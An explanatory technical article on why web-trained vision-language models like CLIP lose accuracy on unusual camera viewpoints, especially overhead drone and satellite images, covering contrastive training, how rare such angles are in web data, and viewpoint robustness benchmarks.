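# Why vision-language models trained on web images do worse from unusual camera viewpoints, especially from above

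## How web-trained vision-language models name what they see, and what a viewpoint shift is

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text to match pictures with words or answer questions about them. Most of its training images and captions come from the web, where people mostly post photographs taken at ground level. Accuracy tends to drop on images taken from less usual viewpoints, especially from above, as in drone and satellite images.

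Pictures taken from above differ from typical web photos in several ways at once. The angle may be rare in the training data. Roofs and the tops of heads replace doors and faces, objects often cover fewer pixels, and the category names a map-maker wants may rarely appear in web captions. Separating these causes requires knowing how a model gets from pixels to a name and what changes when a camera moves.

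### Learning from captions

The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. CLIP is called a contrastive model because training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. They searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. This roughly balanced the subject matter but did not balance the camera angles.

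Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. The encoders turn these into N image vectors and N text vectors, all scaled to length 1. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The results form an N×N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, so each step compared about 1.07 billion combinations, of which 32,768 were true pairs.

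Write s_ij for the similarity of image i and text j. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\big(\log p_i+\log q_i\big)$$

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}$$

The sums run over the whole batch. The image-to-text term, p_i, is the probability the model assigns to image i's true caption among all N captions. The logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1. The text-to-image term, q_i, does the same for each caption over all N images, which is why people call the loss symmetric. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100.

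This loss does not include the camera's viewpoint. Two photographs of the same chair, one from the front and one from the ceiling, are unrelated rows of the table, and only their captions can bring their vectors together. Radford and colleagues altered their training images only by taking random square crops, which don't change the camera angle. If the web has many photographs of chairs from the front and very few from the ceiling, the vector for a chair seen from the ceiling depends largely on what else the image resembles.

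### Choosing a name

Zero-shot classification uses the trained encoders for a task they were not specifically trained to do. The user writes a short text for each candidate category, the text encoder turns each text into a vector, and the program picks the category whose vector is closest to the image's vector.

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy a little. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, probably because web captions are rarely a single word. Averaging the vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. For satellite pictures they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}.", so a prompt can indicate where the camera was. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without any of its labelled training examples.

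A small change in the similarities can change the model's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photo of a bicycle taken from the pavement has similarities of 0.25 to "bicycle", 0.23 to "scooter" and 0.20 to "ladder". Multiplying these by 100 gives 25, 23 and 20. Raising e to each of these powers and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

Now the camera moves overhead, where the wheels look like thin lines. Suppose the similarity to "bicycle" falls to 0.22 and the other two stay the same. The scores become 22, 23 and 20, and "scooter" wins with a probability of about 0.71, against 0.26 for "bicycle". A drop of 0.03 in one similarity is enough to change the model's answer from a confident correct one to a fairly confident wrong one.

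The model's answer also depends on the list of candidate names. Without "scooter" on the list, the model labels the same overhead picture "bicycle" with a probability of 0.88. A high probability therefore means only that one name scored higher than the others on the list, and accuracy on overhead pictures always depends on which other names the list included.

### What a multimodal language model takes over

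A multimodal language model takes in images and text and answers in text. It usually processes an image first with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. Each patch becomes a token, a vector that the network processes much as a language model processes a piece of a word. With 14-pixel patches, a 224×224-pixel image gives 16×16 = 256 tokens, as in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026).

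For zero-shot classification, CLIP represents the whole image as one vector. Multimodal language models more often use a separate vector for each patch of the image. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used LLaVA design, in which CLIP's image encoder produces a vector per patch, a small connector converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model generates an answer from them and the user's prompt. Some models reduce the number of vectors first. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token then covers a square of 56×56 pixels, which could hold several cars in a picture taken from high up.

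Developers often freeze the encoder while they train the rest, so a detail that the encoder drops may never reach the language model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), an early test of this, collected pairs of images that CLIP encodes as nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, encodes as clearly different (below 0.6). It then asked questions about the visible differences, sorted into nine types that included orientation and viewpoint. Across these types, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two multimodal models with CLIP encoders, correlated above 0.7 with CLIP's scores. This is thin support for a correlation, because there are only nine data points and each CLIP score comes from 15 image pairs.

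Swapping the encoder is a better test. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the CLIP encoder in a LLaVA model with a version tuned on many views per object, and left the language model unchanged. On computer-rendered objects seen from unusual angles, the share of generated captions that came close enough to the right category rose from 32.1% to 41.0%. On real photographs of objects in unusual poses, it barely changed, from 58.7% to 59.1%. So the encoder caused some of the errors on the rendered objects, and something else probably limited performance on the photographs.

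A language model can make up for some of the encoder's failures, though. Takishita and colleagues blocked CLIP's encoder from combining the patches that show, for example, a cat's ear with the rest of the picture. The language model could still largely identify the ear, and identification collapsed only when they blocked the same exchange in the language model as well. The language model can repair this kind of damage using the surrounding tokens. If the encoder has represented a whole object as something else, it is much less clear what the language model could use to correct it. Consistent with this, *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) found that multimodal models failed on things their encoder did not recognise, and did better the more the encoder had learned beforehand.

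These experiments used models that are now old, and current designs vary. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still compares CLIP with its successors MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2 as ready-made encoders for language models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a separate vision encoder from Moonshot's own line. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified has no vision encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), it merges raw 16-pixel patches in groups of nine and passes them almost directly to the language model. Such a model can't inherit faults from a contrastive encoder, but it can still be weak on overhead views if its own training images contain few of them.

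### Where the camera is

Four quantities describe a viewpoint, the camera's position and direction relative to an object. Azimuth is the direction around the object, which changes as a person walks round a parked car and photographs the bonnet, then the doors, then the boot. Elevation is the camera's angle above the object's horizontal plane, 0° when it is level with the object and 90° when it is directly overhead. Roll is the camera's rotation about its line of sight, as when someone turns a phone sideways. As the fourth quantity, distance, increases, the object takes up fewer pixels.

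People easily confuse elevation with pitch, which is how far the camera tilts down from the horizontal. On flat ground, the two are equal for an object in the centre of the frame but differ elsewhere. If a drone's camera has a pitch of 45° and its frame spans 30° from top to bottom, cars at the upper edge have an elevation of 30° and those at the lower edge 60°.

A nadir view looks straight down, at a pitch of 90°, while an oblique view looks down at a slant. From directly above, changing the azimuth has the same effect as changing the roll, since circling the object only rotates the image. A nadir photograph also has no natural top, and cars in it point in every direction. Rotation is therefore a larger part of the problem than at street level, where almost everyone holds the camera upright.

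Rotating an image is enough to change the vector an encoder produces for it. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated images of handwritten and printed characters and compared each with its original, using the encoders of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL. Characters are flat, so rotating them revealed no new surface. Similarity stayed high up to about 30° and then declined in all four encoders, most steeply in DINOv2.

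A change of elevation also hides some surfaces and exposes others, and some evidence suggests that models handle it differently. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), researchers trained robot controllers built on vision-language models to act the same way from two camera positions. This improved performance at azimuths, rotations and distances outside the training range, but worsened it at an elevation of 15° after training on pairs at 0° and 8°. This is one robotics experiment with two training runs, but it is a reason to distrust any single "viewpoint robustness" score that combines elevation, azimuth, rotation and distance.

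### Unfamiliar in what respect?

Out-of-distribution data is unlike the training data, but the term is of little use unless it is clear how the data differs. An image can be unusual in camera angle but not in style, or the reverse.

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from tests that changed the style or source of the images. Radford and colleagues tested it on sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of ImageNet categories. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers are less accurate on these collections than on ImageNet itself, and the zero-shot CLIP models reduced that gap by up to 75%. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP scored 88%, less than a simple classifier working on the raw pixels. The researchers searched the training data and found almost no images resembling those digits.

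CLIP copes with sketches but not digits mostly because its web training images include many sketches, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted about 200 million web images into natural photographs and renditions, such as sketches and paintings, and found that at least 7.9% were renditions. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural photographs and another on a random sample of the same size. On test sets cleaned of misplaced images, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% on renditions and the random-sample model scored 39.6%, while the photograph-only model was slightly ahead on natural photographs. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40.8%.

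Varied training data helps somewhat even when it includes no direct examples of what a model is tested on. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP models did better on a style missing from their training data when that data included a wider range of other styles, but they still did worse than a model trained on images like those in the test.

Neither of these experiments varied the camera, so applying them to viewpoint is an inference, though it seems a fair one. A new eye-level photograph of a dog closely resembles images a web-trained model has already seen, and a sketch of a dog at eye level comes from a well-represented category, but aerial images are scarce in web collections. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, one CLIP model scored 72.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, and 45.8% on ImageNet-V+, a set of objects rendered from unusual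 angles.

The viewpoint gap is a model's accuracy on familiar views minus its accuracy on unusual views of the same objects. If a model names 80% of a set of chairs correctly from the front and 55% of the same chairs from above, the gap is 25 points. The 27-point difference between the two test sets is not a viewpoint gap, because the sets contain images of different objects.

Some views, called accidental viewpoints, would be hard for any observer because the angle hides the object's three-dimensional shape. A painting seen exactly edge-on, for example, looks like a thin line, and no amount of training data would let a model recover the picture. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, distinguish these from views that are merely rare, such as a mattress seen from the front, which a model may mistake for a closed laptop because laptops are more common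 from that angle. They ran nine image models on the same objects and measured how much the models' sets of difficult views overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. This fits the distinction well, since the objects' geometry is the same for all nine models but gaps in training data differ from model to model.

### The same vector, or the right name

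One possible fix is viewpoint invariance. Ruan and colleagues define it strictly as equal output for any two views of an object, but for contrastive models they require only that the two views' vectors be within some small distance of each other.

Correct naming doesn't require invariance, because the image's vector can change as long as the right name remains the closest match. In the bicycle example, if the similarity to "bicycle" fell from 0.25 to 0.24, the model would still choose "bicycle", with a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.88. Invariance also doesn't guarantee a correct name, since a model that placed every view of a mattress next to "laptop" would be perfectly invariant but name the mattress incorrectly.

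Full invariance to viewpoint also throws away useful information. A robot needs to know which way a cup's handle points, and a user may ask whether a photograph shows a house from the street or from the air. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) note that a vector with no trace of rotation could not separate a turned object from its mirror image. They also point out that captions sometimes name the viewpoint, so contrastive training can favour keeping such cues. They trained small classifiers on each layer's output in several image models to tell rotated objects from mirrored ones. Most models did best in the middle layers and lost accuracy towards the end, so the final vector, which zero-shot classification uses, often holds less information about pose than the middle layers do.

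Multimodal language models also identify objects better than they identify how the objects have been rotated. Qiu and colleagues gave such models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first would produce the second. On photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B 50.3%, which is chance level. Models did better when the question was only whether both pictures contained the same object. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, GPT-5.2 was right 75.6% of the time on the rotation question, over angles from 10° to 90°. Newer models have since replaced those tested in April 2026.

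## Which camera angles web image-text data contain

Few photographs on the web are taken from above, and their captions probably rarely mention the angle.

### How people photograph objects

People largely agree on the best angle for showing an object, which psychologists call its canonical view. More than forty years ago, Palmer, Rosch and Chase had people rate pictures of a horse from different angles on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). A side view from slightly off the axis was rated best, at 1.60, and the view from above was rated worst, at 6.36.

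In 2012, Mezuman and Weiss compared these preferences with images on the web in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*. For each of the twelve objects in the old experiments, they took the top results from Google's image search (400 pictures each for four objects and 100 each for the rest) and sorted them by hand into groups with similar views. For 11 of the 12 objects, the largest group showed the view people had preferred in the laboratory, or its mirror image. For the horse, it showed the second-best view. This probably wasn't a quirk of Google's ranking, because the most common views in Yahoo's results and in ImageNet were usually the canonical ones too.

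Mezuman and Weiss then extended the search to hundreds of categories, using a program to group pictures by overall layout and a person to check the groups. People seem to photograph the side that best identifies an object, such as an animal's face, rather than the view they usually see or the one that reveals most of its three-dimensional shape. People mostly look down at dogs, for example, but many of the most common dog pictures were taken from the dog's own height. In more than 60% of the categories, the favourite was a plain side or front view, which can hide parts of the object, such as a horse's far legs. About 20% favoured a view between front and side, which reveals more of the shape.

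Photographs posted online are a poor sample of the angles from which people see things every day. A child sees the tops of dogs and tables all the time, but these views are probably much rarer in the web pictures used to train models.

### How far cameras tilt

Liao, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated camera tilt on a much larger scale in *Puffin-World*. They trained a model to predict roll and pitch from a single image and ran it on 28 public datasets containing about 44.5 million images. The table gives the estimated downward tilt for five of these datasets.

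| Dataset | Contents | Images | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC12M | captioned web images for training vision-language models | 10.9 million | 0.3° | 2.8° | 11.8° |
| GPIC | images for training image generators | 4.9 million (sample) | 1.3° | 2.6° | 13.0° |
| Megalith-10M | public-domain photographs for training image generators | 9.4 million | 2.3° | 3.1° | 12.1° |
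| ImageNet-1K | labelled photographs of objects | 1.3 million | 3.7° | 7.8° | 15.7° |
| EgoObjects | nearby objects seen by head-mounted cameras | 0.24 million | 25.6° | 24.5° | 15.3° |

The typical CC12M picture was taken with a nearly level, upright camera. Across the dataset, camera roll has a median of 0° and a standard deviation of 5.7°. GPIC and Megalith-10M, two collections that developers use for newer image generators, have similar camera angles. EgoObjects is very different because its pictures come from head-mounted cameras, which tilt down when people look at the things in their hands.

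In CC12M, the mean tilt is larger than the median, which suggests a minority of pictures that look down steeply. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits how large this minority can be:

$$P(\text{tilt}\ge 45^\circ)\;\le\;\frac{11.8^2}{11.8^2+(45-2.8)^2}\approx 0.07$$

So at most about 7% of the estimates can be 45° or steeper, and the share is probably far lower. This limit applies to the estimates, not the true camera angles, and the estimates are least reliable for steep views. Liao and colleagues trained their estimator on views tilted no more than 45° up or down, so it could easily misread a photograph taken straight down, which has no horizon and no visible vertical lines.

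There is less evidence on azimuth. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) took 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, a public collection of 2.3 billion web images with English captions, and used a CLIP-based classifier to label them as front, side or back views. It found a clear skew towards the front, but calls this result preliminary. *Paparazzi* (2023) found that a standard CLIP model struggles to tell viewpoints apart, so the classifier may have mislabelled many images. The classifier also had no label for views from above.

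Image generators provide indirect evidence about the camera angles in web data, since they learn from the same kind of data. *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens* (2026) describes an attempt to make such models follow a requested camera position. The models kept a strong tendency towards level, centred views, particularly for landmarks such as the Taj Mahal, which tourists nearly always photograph from the same side.

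### Satellite and drone pictures

Satellite pictures are rare on the open web because companies and government agencies own most of them and distribute them through specialised, often paid services. Even the freely available ones usually come without text. Wang, Prabha and colleagues (2023) estimated in *SkyScript* how many are in LAION-2B. They converted 2,000 remote-sensing images (pictures of the ground from aircraft or satellites) and 50,000 other images into CLIP vectors, then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 90% of them to tell the two groups apart. The classifier picked out 726,000 image-text pairs from all of LAION-2B, about 0.03% of the total. They call this subset LAION-RS.

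The classifier's count of 726,000 satellite pictures is rough and could be well above the true number, because the test was too small to show how often the classifier mislabels ordinary pictures. It was right on 99.96% of about 5,200 test images, which means about two mistakes. If both were satellite pictures that it missed, it misses about 1% of them and the count is nearly right. If both were ordinary pictures that it took for satellite pictures, it would mislabel about 0.04% of ordinary pictures. In a collection of 2.3 billion, that makes some 900,000 false hits, more than the classifier found altogether.

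Czerkawski and Francis (2023), in *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO*, used a different method on the larger, multilingual LAION-5B. For each of 3,456 cloud-free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, they looked up the 100 web images with the most similar CLIP vectors. After they dropped duplicates, dead links and images under 256 pixels on a side, 28,572 images remained. They then removed images that were too unlike either the Sentinel-2 image they were matched to or the phrase "a satellite image", which left 24,933 image-text pairs. A language detector classified 40.1% of the captions as English, so only about 10,000 pairs remain for a model that learns from English text.

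The size of LAION-EO depends heavily on the search settings. When Czerkawski and Francis looked up 1,000 neighbours per anchor instead of 100, they got 112,985 pairs, and they expect that LAION-5B contains more. The Sentinel-2 anchors also limit what the search can find. Each pixel covers about 10 metres of ground, which is too coarse to show a car, so a sharp aerial photograph of a car park may not be among any anchor's nearest neighbours. That may be one reason LAION-RS is about 29 times the size of the first LAION-EO, even though it comes only from the English part of LAION-5B.

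Both searches look for pictures that resemble satellite images, so they would not reliably find slanted drone photographs and would not find a bicycle photographed from a balcony. There may be no published count of either kind of photograph.

Drone photos are also rarely taken from straight above. To build *TDBench*, a test of top-down views, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went through 8,629 images in VisDrone, a widely used drone dataset, and judged only 595 of them (6.9%) to be top-down. The rest are oblique. This is one team's judgement of one dataset, but it suggests that adding drone photos to a training set would mostly add slanted views, which still show some walls, car doors and faces. Hou and colleagues say only that LAION-5B "may" contain few top-down images.

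### Captions that leave out the angle

Captions can teach a model to name objects even when they don't mention the viewpoint. For example, a photo of a chair taken from the ceiling and captioned "old kitchen chair" still teaches the model the right name. But without viewpoint words in captions, the model has little reason to learn what "seen from above" looks like, so users can't rely on adding that phrase to a prompt.

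People generally leave out of a caption what seems obvious to them. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated how often things appear in web datasets by counting the captions that mention them, and noted that this fails for things too ordinary to mention, such as phones, shoes and trees. Captions can omit famous people too. Among 100,000 random LAION images, the paper found Abraham Lincoln's face 52 times but his name in only one of the captions. It is a modest inference that captions also omit ordinary camera angles, since a photographer standing on the pavement has even less reason to write "from eye level". A direct count of phrases such as "from above" in web captions would be better evidence.

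Models' responses to such phrases fit this account. In *Farm3D* (2023), researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data, for pictures of animals. The prompt "cow" mostly produced frontal and side views, and adding "side", "front" or "back" didn't help much. Adding "walking away from the camera" did. People probably write captions about what the animal is doing, and that phrase describes an action that also implies where the camera is. *Farm3D* notes that Google's Imagen had responded better to the plain view words than Stable Diffusion did.

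A caption's subject can also indicate the camera angle. *GimbalDiffusion* (2025), a paper on controlling the camera in generated video, notes that a camera pointing straight down is associated with pictures of the ground, and one pointing straight up with sky or ceilings. Without special care in captioning, generators could ignore the requested angle when it conflicted with the described scene. This link between subject and angle probably affects recognition too, because a model whose steep views are mostly of floors, fields and plates of food has learned little that would help it recognize a bus from the same angle.

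Caption writers can supply the missing words for camera angles if asked. The instructions for *ImageInWords* (2024), a set of very detailed human-written descriptions, listed camera angles to consider, including the bird's-eye view and the overhead shot. Liao and colleagues automated the process. They cut 15 million views out of panoramas, so that they knew the exact angle of each, and had a multimodal language model write captions that discuss the camera. Their views stop at 45° of pitch, however, so the data contains none looking straight down.

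### Does accuracy follow the data?

Unusual angles are rare on the web, but that doesn't prove that the rarity causes the errors. The best general evidence for a causal role comes from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which investigates why CLIP loses less accuracy than earlier classifiers on unfamiliar test sets. On ImageNetV2, a newer collection of ImageNet-style photographs, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points and CLIP models about 6.

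A better model tends to do better on every test set, so Fang and colleagues measured what is left after allowing for that, which they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here β gives the accuracy we would expect an ordinary ImageNet classifier to get on the shifted test set if it had the same ImageNet accuracy as model f. If ordinary classifiers with 70% on ImageNet typically get 40% on the shifted set, and a new model with 70% on ImageNet gets 52%, the new model's effective robustness is 12 points.

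The team then tested the effect of the images separately from that of the text. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained CLIP-style models on these images and their text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images and their labels. Both kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, which was close to zero. In a second test, they trained a model on 15 million Flickr images without a language model, using the captions only to find class names, and got results similar to those of CLIP training. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. The models in the first test were weak, with the best caption-trained one reaching only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but both tests support this conclusion.

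It is less clear how much of this applies to viewpoint. ObjectNet is the only one of the team's test sets that varies the camera angle on purpose, and it also varies the background and the object's rotation, so a model could improve on it by handling odd backgrounds better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that adding sketches and paintings to the training set raised accuracy on those kinds of images. Their experiment is clearer evidence that models do worse on a kind of image because the training set has too few of them, but it tested style, not viewpoint.

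Fang and colleagues also draw on earlier work by other teams that randomly removed part of a training set. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness, meaning robustness beyond what general accuracy predicts, stayed the same. If this holds for camera angles, a larger web crawl with the same mix of angles would improve accuracy on both ordinary and unusual views, but increasing effective robustness to unusual angles would require changing the mix.

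Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked at frequency directly. They listed 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns, from 27 test sets. For each concept they counted the training pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained it, using a word index for the captions and an automatic tagger for the pictures. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on four different datasets. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the frequency f grew exponentially:

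$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples thus adds about the same number of points, b. Concepts with more examples might also have more training images that resemble the test images, which would produce the same pattern. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model trained on a collection of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the test sets were removed, and the relation still held.

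That study has no counts of camera angles, so applying its result to them is an analogy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 8 points and that one chair photograph in a thousand is taken from above. If the model learned each view separately, it would score 24 points lower on chairs seen from above, because they are three factors of ten rarer. The real gap should be smaller, because a chair seen from above still has legs, a seat and a familiar colour, which the model has learned about from the other 999 photographs. How much carries over between views has to be measured and can't be worked out from counts alone.

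Switching to another web collection probably won't help much either. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts that are rare in one dataset tend to be rare in the others, even though the datasets' makers collected and filtered them differently. The near-identical tilts of CC12M, GPIC and Megalith-10M suggest the same is true of camera angles.

The most direct evidence that models are more accurate at camera angles common in their training data comes from a related task, estimating the distance to each point in a single photograph. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) estimated the roll of 20,000 photographs from SA-1B, a large photo collection. Nearly all were upright, but there was a small peak near 90° because faulty processing had left some pictures on their side. Most depth models got worse as the test images were rotated, then did noticeably better near 90°, where the accidental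 training examples were. Methods that levelled the images first declined almost steadily, without improving near 90°. This favours the data explanation over the possibility that right-angle turns are simply easier for a network that works on a square grid. These models don't use language, and roll hides no surfaces, unlike a view from above, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any particular claim about naming objects from above.

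### The case that the web has enough

The 726,000 pictures in this 0.03% share amount to more than half the size of ImageNet's training set, which was enough to train many image classifiers. CLIP has clearly learned something from pictures like these. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on seven collections of satellite and aerial scenes, with between 10 and 62 categories each. Without special training, it classified 53.8% of the images correctly on average, far above chance. One view is therefore that a small share matters little when the total is in the billions, and that errors on overhead images must have some other main cause, such as object size or category names.

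Contrastive training gives a model few chances to compare rare images with one another. At a share of 0.03%, a random batch of 32,768 image-text pairs contains about ten satellite pictures. Each is compared with some 32,750 captions of other kinds of picture, which the model can reject by recognising the general look of a satellite image. Only about nine captions require it to tell one satellite scene from another, so it would seldom have to distinguish an orchard from a vineyard.

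Wang and colleagues trained two CLIP models further on LAION-RS alone, so that every comparison was between remote-sensing pictures. The larger model, which OpenAI had trained on its own web collection, improved its average on the seven test sets from 53.8% to 57.9%. The smaller had already trained on all of LAION-2B, including these pairs, and rose only from 49.7% to 50.6%. If the mixed batches had been the main obstacle, the smaller model should have gained more. It seems to have already learned most of what it could from these pairs, although the two models also differ in size and patch width, which may explain part of the difference. The smaller model reached 53.0% when it was trained instead on 2.6 million new pairs with captions from map data. So the hundreds of thousands of satellite pictures on the web were useful but not enough, at least with their original captions.

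## Recognition when only the camera angle changes

To separate the effect of camera angle from other causes of error, researchers show a model the same object from many directions, keeping the distance the same where they can. Most use computer graphics, because a program can draw the same chair at the same size from any direction. Some researchers turn the object and others move the camera. Both methods give the same view of the object, but turning it also changes how light falls on it and can leave a bus lying on its roof in a street.

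### Turning familiar objects

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used a 3D renderer to find poses in which image classifiers fail on objects they easily recognise in their usual position. The paper reports that the classifiers mislabelled these objects in 97% of possible poses, and that a slight turn could be enough to change the answer. Of the poses that fooled one network, Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, both trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Most of this overlap would be expected even without a shared blind spot, because a network that mislabels 97% of all poses will mislabel about 97% of poses picked at random.

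Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, ran a similar test on 38 newer networks, including CLIP. They rendered 27,540 images of 17 objects, including an airliner, a park bench and a shopping cart. They used only objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time within 10° of upright. The networks' accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower on the turned objects than on these near-upright views, and 29.5 points lower on average.

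Accuracy was lowest at a quarter turn, probably because of how the object's outline changes. An object has the same outline, mirrored, when viewed from exactly opposite directions, so its shape is still familiar to the network after a half turn. A quarter turn produces a new outline. For a bus tipped forwards by 90°, this is the rectangle of its roof, as in a drone photo.

Networks trained on more images generally lost less accuracy. CLIP was the exception, and Abbas and Deny note that the other networks with very large training sets had also trained on the ImageNet categories used in the test, while CLIP had not. Telling CLIP in the prompt that the object was in an unusual pose helped slightly. The most robust network had trained on pictures that a program had rotated and sheared. It performed very well when the whole picture was rotated, but it still lost accuracy when the object turned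 in depth, which can reveal parts, such as the roof of a bus, that rotating a flat picture cannot.

### Worst-case views and typical ones

The size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers choose the test views. Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked for the bad ones on purpose. They first built a neural radiance field for each object, which is a network that learns from photographs of the object and can then draw it from new directions. They then searched for viewpoints from which the drawings misled an image classifier. In outline, the search solves

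$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(R(v)),\,y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

Here v is a viewpoint, R(v) is the rendered image of the object from that viewpoint, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss 𝓛 is large when the classifier is wrong. The search adjusts p, a probability distribution over viewpoints, so that viewpoints drawn from it cause large losses on average. The entropy H(p) measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Without the entropy term, the search could produce one isolated bad angle instead of a region of them. Images found this way make up the test set ImageNet-V.

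Its successor, ImageNet-V+, has nearly 100,000 images, ten times as many, according to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the search used to build it. The search uses a Gaussian mixture, which is several bell-shaped distributions added together, so it can cover separate regions of viewpoints where recognition fails for one object, such as one overhead and one behind.

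Both test sets are therefore close to the worst case, and a person walking round an object would see far fewer bad views. The sets are probably not quite the worst case for CLIP, because the searches targeted ordinary image classifiers, and a view that fools one network may not fool another.

The captioning tests in the Omniview-Tuning paper by Ruan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the choice of views matters. Their LLaVA model with the original CLIP encoder gave acceptable captions for 32.1% of images from ImageNet-V+ and 58.8% of images from IM3D, the same group's collection of about 1,000 rendered objects with 100 views each. Both sets are rendered, so the choice of views probably accounts for most of the 27-point difference. On real photographs, the same model scored 67.5% for ordinary poses and 58.7% for unusual ones, a difference of only 9 points.

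Abbas and Deny found an even smaller difference on CO3D, a collection of videos that paid workers made by walking round everyday objects. The 38 networks they tested scored an average of 5.2 points lower on these images than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks, including two CLIP models, did nearly as well on CO3D as on the ordinary photographs. People filming this way probably seldom hold the camera directly above or below the object.

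Deliberate searches for misleading images also work against multimodal language models. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, used a program that cuts the main object out of a single photograph, rebuilds it in 3D with a generative model, and puts it back after turning, shifting or resizing it. The program searches for changes that weaken the match between the image and its correct label, while a second model penalises unnatural-looking results. On these images, the contrastive model OpenCLIP and the captioning model BLIP-2 lost 65% to 80% of their recognition performance, and GPT-4o lost nearly half of its performance on captioning and question answering. These losses are weak evidence of how much angle alone matters, because position and size also changed and a generator made part of every image.

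### Web collections differ in what they teach

Ruan and colleagues also tested contrastive models before any training on multiple views. All four models in the table use ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches. The scores are zero-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ | ImageNet minus ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.4 | 60.3 | 45.8 | 29.6 |
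| OpenCLIP | 75.2 | 65.7 | 53.2 | 22.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 79.6 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 18.5 |
| MetaCLIP | 79.1 | 77.3 | 66.4 | 12.7 |

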